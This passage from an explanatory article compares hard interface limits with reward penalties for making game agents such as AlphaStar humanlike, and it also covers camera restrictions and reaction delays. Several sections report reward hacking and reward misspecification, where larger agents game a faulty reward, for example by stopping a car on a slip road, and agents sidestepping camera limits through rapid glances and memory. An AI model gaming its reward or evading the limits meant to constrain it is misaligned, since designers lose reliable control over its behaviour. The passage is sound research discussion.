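The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) attributes the difficulty to randomness. A problem with a single fixed reward always has an optimal policy that involves no chance, but a constrained problem may need a random policy. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Any strategy breaks even against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, but only playing all three equally often leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, the right multiplier makes the correct policy one of the best responses without singling it out. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) proves a related result for a wider class of problems. No fixed reward can express these problems, but they can be solved as a game in which the reward keeps changing.

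Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by continuing to update the multiplier after training and making it one of the agent's inputs. During training, the agent learns how to act at every value of the multiplier. In use, the multiplier rises when the agent has fallen short of a requirement and falls when it has more than met it, so its value reflects past violations. Under their assumptions, the agent meets its constraints with probability one and comes close to the best possible reward. For a StarCraft agent, this would fix the faulty stopping point in the table but not the bursts, because the method still guarantees only a long-run average.

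A fixed penalty is enough when, at the right penalty size, exactly one policy has the highest penalized reward and that policy stays within the limit. A designer can seldom verify this without first solving the constrained problem.

### Blocking and discouraging

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes a more general case for hard limits. The paper is mainly about learning a reward function from human feedback, but it proposes that designers could also learn side-constraints, which block certain actions outright. Blocking an action can be more effective than giving it a large negative reward, because the agent may make up the loss with larger rewards later. The danger is greatest with reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what its designer wanted, because an agent that can collect almost unlimited reward this way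 can offset almost any penalty.

Leike and colleagues add that errors in the agent's model of the world could make this worse. An agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions may wrongly expect a huge reward from a forbidden action. It will then accept the penalty and do the harm, even though the reward never arrives. A hard limit prevents the action even when the agent's predictions are wrong.

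They argue this but do not test it experimentally, and the argument applies less to games where the reward for winning is fixed. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a penalty of 2 for the first excess action always outweighs the gain, even if the burst guarantees victory. But an untrained agent acts more or less at random and will incur the penalty constantly, so the easiest thing for it to learn may be to do as little as possible.

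According to Leike and colleagues, the main drawback of blocking is the extra work for people, who have to understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes. They suggest that in some domains people might need help from other AI agents to do this. Limiting click speed is easy, because a designer can look up how fast people click. Deciding what to block is much harder when an action is harmless in most situations and unacceptable in a few.

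### The case for penalties

A person under sudden attack may click far faster than usual for a few seconds. A hard cap at the usual rate would prevent an agent from doing the same, while a penalty lets it exceed that rate when enough is at stake. But a penalty also lets the agent use a burst of fast clicking to decide the outcome, so this flexibility is an advantage only if the designer is willing to accept some bursts.

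Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Like RL*, found a need for this kind of leeway in Banana Collector, a game in which agents tend to shake and spin. An agent has to shake a little to collect bananas effectively, and researchers usually can't tell how much to allow until they have run experiments. If they set the limit badly, training may stall or produce a weak player. Ho and colleagues therefore turned the constrained problem around:

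min C(π) subject to R(π) ≥ V

The agent minimises its inhuman behaviour while keeping its score above a floor V, with a suggested value of 80 per cent of the best score an agent reaches without limits. This suits a game character that has to play competently and look natural. It would not suit a fair match, because it protects the agent's strength but sets no limit on its inhuman behaviour.

Penalties can also cover behaviour that is hard to block at the interface. An aimless spin, for example, is made up of ordinary turns that the agent may need at other times, so software can't simply refuse them. A penalty only needs a detector that can recognise the behaviour in a record of play. Roy and colleagues use signals that are 1 when the character shows the behaviour and 0 when it does not. A detector's mistakes do less damage in a penalty, where a false alarm slightly lowers the agent's reward,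 than in an interface, where it takes control away in the middle of a game.

Finally, a penalty gives the agent more immediate feedback than a hard limit. If the agent loses 0.01 reward as soon as it acts too fast, the learning algorithm can connect the loss to the action. When the interface silently discards a command, the only consequence may be a slightly lower chance of winning many minutes later. Designers can reduce this problem by showing the agent how many actions it has left. Without this information, the agent may keep sending commands that have no effect, and act at full speed when someone runs it without the limiter.

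Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for soft preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. They advise enforcing a requirement directly where the structure of the problem allows it, so that it holds throughout training, and using multipliers otherwise. A cap on commands per second is among the easiest requirements to enforce directly.

Weitzman's rule for pollution gives a similar answer. It favours setting quantities when the benefit of each further reduction changes steeply with the amount, and setting prices when it changes slowly compared with the cost of reducing. Weitzman illustrated the steep case with an imagined emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for aircraft might bring disastrously few, so it is better to order the number required. A match against a professional resembles the rescue, because a single superhuman burst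 at the decisive moment can spoil the result. Camera shake in a game character is closer to the gradual case, since each extra shake makes the character only slightly less believable.

The two methods can also be combined. Weitzman (2018) notes that a price combined with a floor and a ceiling on quantity outperforms either a price or quantity limits alone, because each is a special case of the combination. A game agent could have a hard cap at a professional's peak rate, and a penalty below the cap to discourage it from playing at that peak all game. This assumes the designer sets both well, and a badly chosen penalty could still leave the agent too passive to play.

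### What a hard limit guarantees

An interface limit guarantees only that the variable it restricts stays within bounds. Constraint-Aware Decision Support mentions HardNet, a final layer for neural networks that forces the output to satisfy a set of linear inequalities whatever the rest of the network has learned. The guarantee is mathematical, but it covers only those inequalities. Similarly, a cap of five commands in any second limits how many commands the agent sends, but the agent may still place each one on the exact pixel or send them to five different battles.

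Capping one variable makes the others more valuable. If clicks are capped, for example, training favours policies that get more out of each click. A penalty also fails to restrain anything its detector does not measure, but a hard limit can more easily give a false sense of security because the measured variable never exceeds its bound. AlphaStar's bursts of rapid actions in December 2018 did not break its speed cap because the cap applied to an average.

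## Experiments that tried both on the same task

Few researchers have tested a hard limit and a penalty on the same task, and most of them were trying to prevent useless or dangerous actions rather than inhuman ones. Even so, their experiments are the best evidence on how the two methods affect learning. They also show what an agent does when someone removes a limit after training.

### Blocking and penalising invalid commands

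In a strategy game, many commands make no sense at a given moment, such as moving a unit that doesn't exist. A designer can penalise the agent for these commands or mask them by setting their probability to zero before the agent chooses.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared the two methods in μRTS, a minimal real-time strategy game. The agent had a base and a worker, and up to 200 time steps to harvest resources. It scored one point for each resource collected and another for each one delivered. For every command, the agent had to select a map cell containing one of its units. Usually only two cells qualified, so a random choice was valid one time in eight on the smallest map and one time in 288 on the largest.

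The table gives the average points per game after training, over four training runs per condition.

| Map | No penalty | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 | Mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 30.25 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 40 | 17.4 |

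The masked agents found their first reward within 0.1 per cent of the training time, while the others needed between 0.4 and 3.4 per cent. Penalties reduced invalid commands. On the largest map, agents without a penalty selected an invalid cell about 198 times a game, while agents with a penalty of 0.01 or 0.1 never did. But the penalised agents hardly harvested anything, because they had learned to avoid the penalty without learning the task.

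The μRTS results are weaker evidence against penalties on superhuman speed than they appear. Invalid commands had no effect in the game, so the penalty never had to outweigh an advantage from breaking the rule. Agents with neither a penalty nor a mask also faced a hard limit, because the game ignored their invalid commands, and they too failed on the three larger maps. The mask helped because it confined the agent's choices to commands that worked. Agents may therefore learn more easily under a speed cap if they can choose only commands the cap allows than if software silently discards the excess.

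Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain why learning without a mask is slow. Suppose an agent in a corridor tries to descend a staircase that isn't there. Training makes "descend" less probable in the corridor, but the same network weights also determine its probability elsewhere. By the time the agent reaches a staircase, it may almost never try to descend. For an agent with n actions that starts with no preferences, the probability of the suppressed action is at most

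e^(−K) / n

where K is the sum of all the downward pushes so far. In the survival game Craftax, which has 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. Invalid actions in Craftax carried no penalty, and adding one would presumably push the probability down faster.

*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) argues that penalties make an agent need many more trials to learn which actions are permitted. Whether an action is permitted is fixed, but a penalty mixes that information into a reward that varies by chance.

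After a billion training steps, the unmasked agents in Craftax had largely caught up with the masked ones. Three types of network averaged 26.9, 36.7 and 43.9 points without a mask, and 30.4, 38.3 and 45.6 with one. The gap was much larger in μRTS, where agents trained for 500,000 steps, but the games also differ, so training time may not be the only reason.

### Removing the limit after training

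When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from trained agents, the scores fell, especially on the larger maps. On the largest map, the agents selected an invalid cell about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps, so they had not learned to stay within the limit. Huang and Ontañón emphasise that these agents still harvested far more than the penalised ones.

Suppose four actions are equally likely, at 25 per cent each. Masking one reduces its probability to zero and raises the others to 33 per cent. The training update then adjusts the network's scores for the three available actions, but the masked action contributes nothing to the update, so the agent gets no direct evidence about whether that action is good or bad. Once the mask is removed, the action's probability depends on whatever score the network happens to give it.

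In Craftax, agents that had averaged 45.6 points with the mask scored −0.9 without it. Zabounidis and colleagues found that the network's internal activity was much the same whether or not an action was valid, with a correlation of about 0.8. They then trained the network to predict which actions were valid as well as to play, and agents that used these predictions as a mask scored 43.2. This shows that an agent can learn to recognise a limit, but not that it would choose to avoid invalid actions, because the predictions still blocked them.

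A hard limit therefore doesn't by itself teach an agent to respect it. Invalid commands in these games have no effect, but if someone lifted the cap on a speed-limited agent, its fast commands would take effect, although the agent would have had no practice in using them well.

Penalizing an agent for relying on the limit can help. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained agents to fly a simulated drone in a figure of eight within bounds on position, speed and tilt. A safety filter changed each unsafe command by the smallest amount that would keep the drone within bounds. One group of agents trained with the filter and lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction. Another trained without the filter and lost a fixed amount of reward for each violation.

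In tests with the filter on, the best agents from the two groups scored almost the same, 214 and 210 out of a possible 250. During training, however, the agents with the filter broke the bounds in about 0.2 per cent of steps, and the others in 67 to 83 per cent.

The size of the correction penalty mattered most when the researchers switched the filter off. The filter-trained agents' scores fell to 11 and 31 at penalty weights of 0.1 and 1, but stayed at 211 and 202 at weights of 10 and 100. All the agents violated the bounds without the filter, but those trained with higher penalties did so less often. A penalty can therefore teach agents some restraint that the filter alone does not, but it does not guarantee that they will stay within the bounds.

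The comparison has two weaknesses. The filter-trained agents began every training episode in a state that the filter had certified as safe, so the filter was not the only difference. The figure of eight also extended slightly beyond the permitted area, which rewarded agents for leaving that area when the filter was off.

### Correcting actions and penalising the corrections

The drone's filter uses action projection, which *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines as moving an unsafe action to the closest safe one. Action replacement substitutes a safe action that need not be the closest. Both methods change an action the agent has already chosen, whereas masking restricts which actions it can choose.

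Projection can hide information from the learning algorithm. Suppose a cap allows five commands a second. An agent that requests six and an agent that requests sixty both get five, so they receive the same reward and training does not favor the more moderate request. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. A common remedy is to subtract reward in proportion to how far the projection moved the action.

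They tested the penalty on four tasks. For agents that choose actions at random from learned probabilities, it clearly improved scores in balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone, and slightly improved them in managing a building's energy use. It slightly lowered scores in a navigation task where the shortest route passes close to obstacles. With another learning algorithm, a large penalty could badly hurt performance on the pendulum task.

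A game agent under a speed cap probably resembles the navigator more than the pendulum. Keeping a pendulum upright is both safe and rewarding, but in a StarCraft battle the agent gains by acting as fast as the cap allows. A penalty for reaching the cap could therefore make it fight more slowly than the rules require. Markgraf and colleagues kept the projection in place throughout, so their results concern whether to add a penalty to a hard limit, not which of the two to use.

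*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compared training under a hard safeguard, called a filter, with training that lacked one. It reports that agents trained under either of two filters earned almost identical rewards on a goal-reaching task. Agents trained without a filter by constrained policy optimisation, a method for solving the constrained decision problem, earned substantially less in the same training time.

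*Learning When to Act* (2026) relates more directly to speed, because its agents chose how long to wait before each new action. A reward for stability could not replace the hard safety shield. With the shield, agents used fewer control steps per episode, by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, apparently because it made longer waits between actions safe. In these tasks, unlike in StarCraft, the agent had no reason to act faster than necessary.

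### Human muscles and simulated movement

The maximum torque, or turning force, that a human joint can produce depends on how far the joint is bent and how fast it is moving. It also depends on the position of other joints, because some muscles cross more than one. Animators often simplify this to a fixed maximum for each joint, together with a penalty on total torque.

In *Synthesis of Biologically Realistic Human Motion Using Joint Torque Actuation*, Jiang, Van Wouwe and colleagues (2019) expected both a fixed torque limit and a plain torque penalty to produce unnatural movement. A fixed limit allows torques that no person could produce in some postures. A plain penalty counts force from passively stretched tissue as effort, although that force takes the body little energy.

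They used a detailed simulation of human muscles to generate a million combinations of posture, movement and torque. They trained a neural network on these to calculate the smallest correction that would make a torque humanly possible, and the simulator then applied the corrected torque. A second network estimated the least muscular effort needed to produce a given torque, which could be used instead of the plain penalty.

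The first test sought the highest possible jump from a crouch. With the muscle-derived limits, the figure's centre of mass reached 1.26 metres, almost the same as the 1.27 metres in the full muscle simulation. With a fixed limit of 200 newton metres on every joint, it reached 1.6 metres without exceeding the limit, but it jumped in a way that no person could. It bent its knees and ankles extremely far to lengthen the push, and in one such posture it used a torque of 163 newton metres at a joint where the muscle-derived limits allowed about 102.

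The jump test involved no effort penalty, so it compares a good hard limit with a crude one. The walking and running tests come closer to comparing a limit with a penalty, because Jiang and colleagues varied the weight on the penalty. With the crude, fixed limits and a plain penalty, the walking agents moved their ankles unnaturally fast and twisted from side to side. When the target speed rose to a run, they hopped rapidly, and no penalty weight the researchers tried corrected this. Agents with the muscle-derived limits and the same kind of penalty learned to run.

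Replacing the plain penalty with one based on the estimate of muscular effort produced longer, slower strides and less twisting in walking, but made a negligible difference in running.

Jiang and colleagues judged how natural the movement was mainly by looking at it. They also compared joint torques during running with measurements from people. The two matched fairly well at the hip and ankle but not at the knee. They chose not to tune the fixed limits for each task, and they acknowledge that trial and error might have found better ones.

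More recent work on humanoid robots also moves away from fixed-weight penalties. *ECO* (2026) reports that adjusting the weight on energy use did not bring a walking robot's energy use within the desired range, so it treats energy as a constraint instead. Training became less stable with more constraints, and the final method has only two. A designer imposing many human limits through training could face the same difficulty. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) removes smoothness penalties from the reward and may end a training episode when the robot breaks a limit. The limits can come directly from measured movements. Neither method physically blocks a movement, so neither tests an interface limit.

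### More capable agents and faulty rewards

A penalty that works on a weak agent may fail on a stronger one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks and trained neural networks of different sizes on them. With five of the rewards, larger networks did worse at what the designers wanted, and in four of those five, performance dropped suddenly at a certain size.

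In one task, networks controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged the car into the traffic, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway did not have to slow down.

Four of the nine faulty rewards measured the right things but gave one of them too little weight, much like a penalty set too low. Only one of these four led larger networks to the wrong behavior, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or measured it in too small an area. Nine invented examples are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that counting the wrong thing, such as raw APM instead of EPM, may be more dangerous than setting a penalty weight slightly wrong.

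A low penalty weight can still harm performance when training runs longer. In the Atari game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues gave an agent too small a penalty for jerky movement. Its true performance improved at first and then declined, while the reward it was trained on kept rising.

They also varied the interface while leaving the reward unchanged. In a traffic task, they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the faulty reward roughly constant but reduced true performance. In a simulated epidemic, more testing gave the agent better information about infections, and true performance again fell slightly. Restricting an agent's precision or information may reduce the harm from a badly designed penalty as well as make the agent more humanlike. The evidence is limited because each check used only one task.

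### The studies side by side

Only Jiang and colleagues aimed for humanlike behaviour and compared different limits and penalties as ways to achieve it. None of these studies tested a cap on a game agent's speed against a penalty for excess speed, the comparison a designer of human limits most needs.

| Study and task | Hard limit | Penalty | Result | Confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Ontañón: harvesting in a strategy game | Mask on invalid unit selections | 0 to 1 per invalid command | Mask solved every map; penalties solved only the smallest | Invalid commands never helped the agent; short training |
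| Zabounidis and colleagues: survival and dungeon games | Mask on all invalid actions | None in Craftax; a small one in the dungeon game | Mask slightly better in Craftax; collapse when removed | Mostly compares a mask with commands that do nothing |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues: drone flight | Filter that corrects unsafe commands | For violations, or for corrections by the filter | Similar scores with the filter on; far fewer violations in training with it | Filter-trained agents also had safe starting states |
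| Markgraf and colleagues: balancing, navigation and energy use | Projection to the nearest safe action | For the size of the correction | Added penalty often helped, but not in navigation | No test of a penalty without projection |
| Jiang and colleagues: human movement | Muscle-derived or fixed torque limits | Plain torque or estimated muscular effort | Muscle-derived limits gave more natural movement | Fixed limits not tuned; naturalness judged mainly by eye |
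| Pan and colleagues: traffic and epidemic control | Coarser actions or poorer observations | Faulty reward, kept unchanged | True performance higher with the more limited interface | One task for each variation; no corrected penalty for comparison |

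## Restricting what the agent can see

People play StarCraft II one screen at a time, so they have to manage what DeepMind calls an "economy of attention". A designer can reproduce some of this constraint by changing the form in which the agent receives information about the game.

### Types of observation channel

The least restrictive channel that respects the fog of war gives the agent a list of every object the player may see, with its exact position, health and other properties. AlphaStar had this channel in December 2018. The news report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) likens it to zooming out as far as possible, and distinguishes it from a "maphack", a cheat that reveals what the fog hides. The agent never has to choose where to look. Korzekwa points out that it also doesn't need the actions a human uses to look around, and can more easily control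 units in several places at once.

With a camera view, the agent gets a filtered list, with full details only for objects inside a rectangle. It must use actions to move the rectangle, so it has to choose where to look, but it still doesn't have to recognise anything by sight. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind said that AlphaStar "sees numbers". TLO said the agent might be able to work out that it had the advantage in a battle of 32 units against 31, but he considered such cases marginal because people are good at judging a battle by intuition.

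An agent given screen pixels receives the picture that the game draws for a human player. It has to identify each unit and estimate its health from a small bar, and it cannot see units hidden behind others. This reproduces much of the work of human vision, but not its limits. A person sees sharply only near the centre of their gaze, while a neural network can process the whole picture in equal detail. Training on pixels also takes more computation, because the game has to draw every frame.

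A physical camera pointed at a monitor, as in the proposed Grok match, adds blur, glare and delay. It also makes the limit easier for outsiders to check, if they can confirm that the agent has no other connection to the game's data. But a good camera still captures the whole screen sharply in every frame. Like pixel input, a camera doesn't limit how much of the screen the agent can take in at once or how much it remembers.

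### OpenAI Five's unrestricted view

OpenAI's agent OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019 without a camera limit. In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight over a map, and each player controls one hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the agent received about 16,000 values every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. OpenAI's Greg Brockman compared seeing only every fourth frame to "playing with your eyes closed and opening them every four frames" (The Register, *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*, 2018).

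Berner and colleagues took care to give the agent only information that a human player could also obtain, but the agent received all of it at every step, while a human has to click on different parts of the map to see it. They supplied the information as data rather than screen images because they wanted to study planning rather than vision, and because drawing every frame would have required many times more computation. They did not believe that the differences significantly biased the comparison with human players.

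This is more plausible for Dota 2 than for StarCraft, because a player with one hero has less need to look elsewhere than a player with several bases and armies. But the wider view also helped with teamwork. Five copies of the network each controlled one hero, and all received nearly identical observations. Human teammates each watch their own screen and have to tell one another what they notice. According to The Register, the data also let the bots calculate the exact range of their attacks, which human players cannot do.

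OpenAI Five therefore had no information that was hidden from human players, but it did not have to work to gather what it knew, as a human does. AlphaStar's camera was an attempt to add this stricter requirement.

### AlphaStar's camera and its leaks

In the October 2019 version of AlphaStar, the camera view was a rectangle of 32 by 20 game units, which would cover just under 3 per cent of a map 150 units square. The interface hid most details of enemy units outside the rectangle, and the agent could take certain actions, such as placing a building, only inside it. DeepMind also counted each camera move towards the cap on the agent's rate of actions, so moving the camera left fewer actions for giving orders.

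Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that the agent never received information that a human using the camera could not in principle get, and that it could not act outside its view. The published paper describes a looser limit. The table lists what Vinyals and colleagues say the agent could observe and do, beside the nearest human equivalent.

| Information or ability | AlphaStar | Human player |
|---|---|---|
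| Visible enemy units outside the camera view | Owner, position and display type | Coloured marks on the minimap |
| Time until a unit can fire again | Exact value | Has to judge from the animation |
| Armour upgrades of an enemy unit in view | Listed | Has to check or remember |
| Units hidden behind other units | Listed separately | Has to infer that they are there |
| Cloaked enemy units in view | Listed, with most details missing | A faint shimmer that is easy to miss |
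| Selecting units | Any set of units, anywhere on the map | Units on screen, or groups set up in advance |
| Targeting places outside the view | Possible for many actions, and more accurate than a human | Possible through the minimap, but imprecise |

The display type in the first row is separate from the unit type and shows, for example, whether an entry is a remembered image of a building now covered by fog. The agent therefore knew that something of the enemy's was at a certain spot, but the interface did not identify it. A human can learn nearly as much from the minimap, so this is one of the smaller leaks.

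The agent's view of its own side may be a larger gap in the restrictions. The paper's rules hide details only about the opponent's units. The agent apparently still received the health and orders of all its own units, and the progress of everything its buildings were producing, wherever the camera was. A human has to move the camera or select the units and buildings to check most of this.

Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent did not seem to exploit its extra abilities to select and target, which they attribute to its training on human games. Their evidence is TLO's statement, which calls the agent fair overall but does not mention selecting or targeting. If they are right, the agent was restrained by habits it learned through imitation and a penalty for departing from them, and the interface would not have stopped it from using these abilities if they had helped it win.

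The view limit also did not apply to every part of the training process. AlphaStar's learning algorithm judged how well a game was going with a second network, the value function, which received the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own. In a test against fixed opponents, Vinyals and colleagues found that agents trained this way won 82 per cent of games, compared with 22 per cent when the value function received only the agent's observations. The value function was not used in matches, so the agent did not see through the fog of war during play. But its training used information that a human can get only by watching replays afterwards.

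### How much the camera weakened the agent

In an informal survey that Korzekwa ran after the matches, the twenty people who gave usable answers rated camera control and peak speed as the two most important factors in AlphaStar's games against MaNa. Those ratings are only opinion, but Vinyals and colleagues also measured the camera's effect in an ablation, training one agent with the camera interface and one without. Both agents played against StarCraft II's built-in opponent at "elite", the strongest level they used. The agent with the camera won 87 per cent of its games, and the agent without it won 96 per cent.

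The camera lowered the agent's win rate from 96 to 87 per cent. In a separate test limited to Protoss against Protoss, additional training on games won by very strong players raised the win rate by the same amount, from 87 to 96 per cent.

Both agents in the camera ablation had learned only by imitating humans. Reinforcement learning could narrow the gap, because an agent that practises with a camera can learn where to point it, or widen it, because an agent that sees the whole map can learn tactics that no human in the recordings could carry out. The elite opponent was also far weaker than a professional, so games against it provide little evidence of how much the camera matters in a hard match.

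In January 2019, in an earlier comparison that included reinforcement learning, DeepMind trained two new agents for seven days against the existing league, one with the whole-map list and one with a camera. The camera agent started behind but almost caught up, and exceeded a rating of 7,000 on DeepMind's internal leaderboard. This suggests that training can make up for most of the disadvantage of using a camera, at least in games against other programs.

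### The game the camera prototype lost

MaNa played the camera prototype live on 24 January 2019. The agent built a large army of Stalkers, a basic ranged unit. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, MaNa beat it by scouting carefully and building an overpowering army of Immortals. He also harassed the agent's base with a few units carried by a flying transport, and the agent kept pulling its army back to deal with them. One reader suggested that the headline should instead list the two records separately, 10–0 for the whole-map agents and 0–1 for the camera agent.

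That headline would imply that the camera decided the result, and Korzekwa gives some evidence that it contributed. The prototype seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map, and less willing to split its forces, than the agents that had beaten MaNa in December. It also had to remember what was happening outside the camera view, which the December agents could always see.

Shorter training is another possible explanation, since the prototype had trained for half as long as the agents that beat MaNa. Korzekwa notes that the agents that played TLO had about as much training as the prototype, and that they lost 94 per cent of their training games against the agents that later beat MaNa.

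All the agents may also have had a weakness that MaNa needed several games to find. Agents in the league learn to defend only against tactics that other agents use, and perhaps none of them harassed a base as MaNa did. Korzekwa thinks the camera and the shorter training were the main causes of the loss, but finds this third possibility hard to dismiss. A columnist at The Escapist doubted that the restricted vision caused the loss.

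DeepMind's internal ratings support the idea of a hidden weakness. Its charts put the agents that beat MaNa at nearly 7,000 and the camera prototype above 7,000, despite the prototype's shorter training. If those ratings were a good guide to strength against humans, neither the camera nor the training time should have mattered much. A weakness that other programs never exploited would not have lowered the rating. Later games also support this idea. Players who believed they had met AlphaStar on the public server in mid-2019 shared replays in which it blocked itself into its own base, crowded its army into bottlenecks and kept using failing tactics. Korzekwa considers these flaws similar to the one MaNa exploited.

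The explanations can be true together, since an agent that sees one screen at a time may be easier to distract with a small raid. The result may also have been chance, since even an agent that usually beat MaNa could have a one-in-five chance of losing any single game. DeepMind had a whole-map agent with the same seven days of training, so a series of games between MaNa and each agent would have helped to isolate the effect of the camera.

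### Looking quickly and remembering everything

An agent can obey a camera limit and still pay attention to more than any human could. Suppose it may take 22 actions in five seconds, as AlphaStar could, and spends half of them on moving the camera. It then sees 11 screens every five seconds, or 132 a minute, while the human players in the replays that Peters and colleagues studied averaged 8.42 a minute. If the 11 screens don't overlap, they cover 31 per cent of the example map, which is 150 units square, and the agent still has 11 actions left for orders.

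The agent also gets more than a person does from each view of the screen. AlphaStar's observation could include up to 512 objects, and the network received all their listed properties in a single step. In the laboratory, people have trouble following even four fast-moving discs. Someone who moved the camera to a battle for a quarter of a second would notice roughly where the armies stood, while the agent would receive the health of every unit on the screen.

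The agent can then remember what it has seen. AlphaStar's policy included a memory network that carried forward information from every earlier observation in the game. Such a network compresses what it stores and may lose details, but training favors keeping whatever helps to win. With frequent glances and a good memory, an agent could maintain a nearly current picture of the whole map and recover much of the advantage that the camera was meant to remove.

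AlphaStar does not seem to have gone this far. TLO remarked in the 2019 paper that when he did several things at once, the agent with the camera "doesn't always catch everything at the same time". DeepMind had earlier argued that even the whole-map version focused its attention, because it "switched context" about 30 times a minute, about as often as MaNa and TLO did. That is weaker evidence, since an agent that can see the whole map may act in one place while it monitors all the others.

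A designer can prevent rapid camera flicking with a separate cap on camera moves, set from human replays, or with a minimum time the camera must stay in one place. Memory is harder to restrict because it is part of the policy, which interface limits don't affect. Shortening the agent's memory would also make it forget things that any competent player remembers, such as the location of the enemy's base.

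## Delaying the agent's reactions

An agent that sees only one screen at a time can still respond within milliseconds to anything that appears on it. A designer can prevent this by putting a fixed delay between the agent and the game, which sets a minimum reaction time.

### How a delay works

Software can delay either the agent's observations or its actions. To delay observations, it stores recent ones in a queue and passes on the oldest, so the agent sees the game as it was, say, a quarter of a second ago. To delay actions, it shows the agent the current state of the game but holds each action before sending it to the game. Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) used a queue of actions in *At Human Speed*. Each new action joins the back of the queue and the action at the front goes to the game, so a queue of length d delays every action by exactly d steps.

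Acting less often is a different restriction. An agent that acts four times a second may happen to observe the game just after an event and respond at once. If an agent acts every f frames, the gap between actions adds only (f − 1)/2 frames to its reaction time on average. With a queue as well, the total is

reaction time = d · f + (f − 1)/2 frames

In a game that runs at 60 frames a second, an agent with d = 7 and f = 2 has a reaction time of 14.5 frames, or 242 milliseconds. That is close to a human's reaction time, but the agent still sends 30 actions a second, or 1,800 a minute.

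To act well under a delay, an agent has to remember the actions whose effects it has not yet seen. Suppose a car is one metre to the left of its line, each steering command moves it one metre to the right, and commands take effect three steps late. An agent that looks only at the car's position will steer right, see no change, and steer right again. By the time it sees the first correction, it has sent four commands, and the car ends up three metres too far to the right. An agent that remembers its first command can wait for it to take effect.

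Firoiu and colleagues showed their agent the queue of pending actions along with the state of the game. In principle this gives the agent all the information it needs, but it also gives the agent many more situations to learn about. With |A| possible actions and a delay of d steps, the number of situations grows by a factor of |A|^d, which is about 1.3 trillion for 54 actions and a delay of seven steps.

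### Predicting past the delay in Super Smash Bros.

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a fighting game in which players try to knock each other out of the arena. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained an agent that reacted in two frames, or 33 milliseconds. It scored more knockouts than it suffered against each of ten ranked professionals. The main criticism of the agent was its reaction speed, so the researchers also trained delayed versions, which received the most recent frames and the agent's actions on them. Agents with delays of two or four frames were still fairly strong, but play became much worse at delays of around six to ten frames.

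The 2018 experiments showed the same pattern in other games. Delays of up to 333 milliseconds were tested on six Atari games. Longer delays clearly lowered scores on five of them and gave mixed results on Ms. Pacman. In Smash Bros., agents with longer delays also did much worse against the game's built-in opponent. A Smash Bros. character can be in any of more than three hundred animation states, such as jumping, rolling or stunned, and the right action depends on which state the character will be in when the command arrives.

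Firoiu and colleagues responded by adding a second neural network, P, which predicts the next state of the game from a state and an action. Starting from the current state s(t), it works through the pending actions in order:

ŝ(0) = s(t)

ŝ(i + 1) = P(ŝ(i), a(t − d + i)), for i from 0 to d − 1

The result, ŝ(d), estimates the state in which the agent's next action will take effect, and the agent uses that estimate to choose the action. Training compares each prediction with what happened. It also credits an action only with rewards that arrive after the action has left the queue, since the action cannot have caused earlier ones.

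Firoiu and colleagues cite the flash-lag effect, an optical illusion in which people see a moving object ahead of its true position, as evidence that the human brain, too, extrapolates to make up for its own slowness. This extrapolation also lets people return a tennis serve.

Prediction slightly worsened results against the built-in opponent, which is weak and easy to exploit. But when delayed agents trained against one another, the one that predicted across its whole delay beat, by a wide margin, both the one that predicted across half of it and the one that did not predict. The researchers then tested agents against Professor Pro, the top player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world.

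| Delay | Prediction | Training | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | None | 7 days | 0 | 6 |
| 200 ms | Whole delay | 3 days | 3 | 5 |
| 233 ms | Whole delay | 10 days | 2 | 5 |

These games are weak evidence that prediction helped against a human. If the two agents with a 200-millisecond delay were equally strong, the one with prediction would still take all three wins by chance about 15 per cent of the time. The contest between agents is better evidence. Both tests also show that the delay mattered, because the undelayed agent of 2017 had come out ahead of professionals and none of the delayed agents did.

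The predictor treats the opponent as part of the environment, so it has no separate model of what the opponent might choose. Smash Bros. partly offsets this limitation because a player generally cannot abort an attack once it has begun, and some attacks last on the order of seconds. Prediction also takes computing time, and at a delay of nine steps (300 milliseconds) the agent could no longer run fast enough to play a human in real time.

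### OpenAI Five's reaction time

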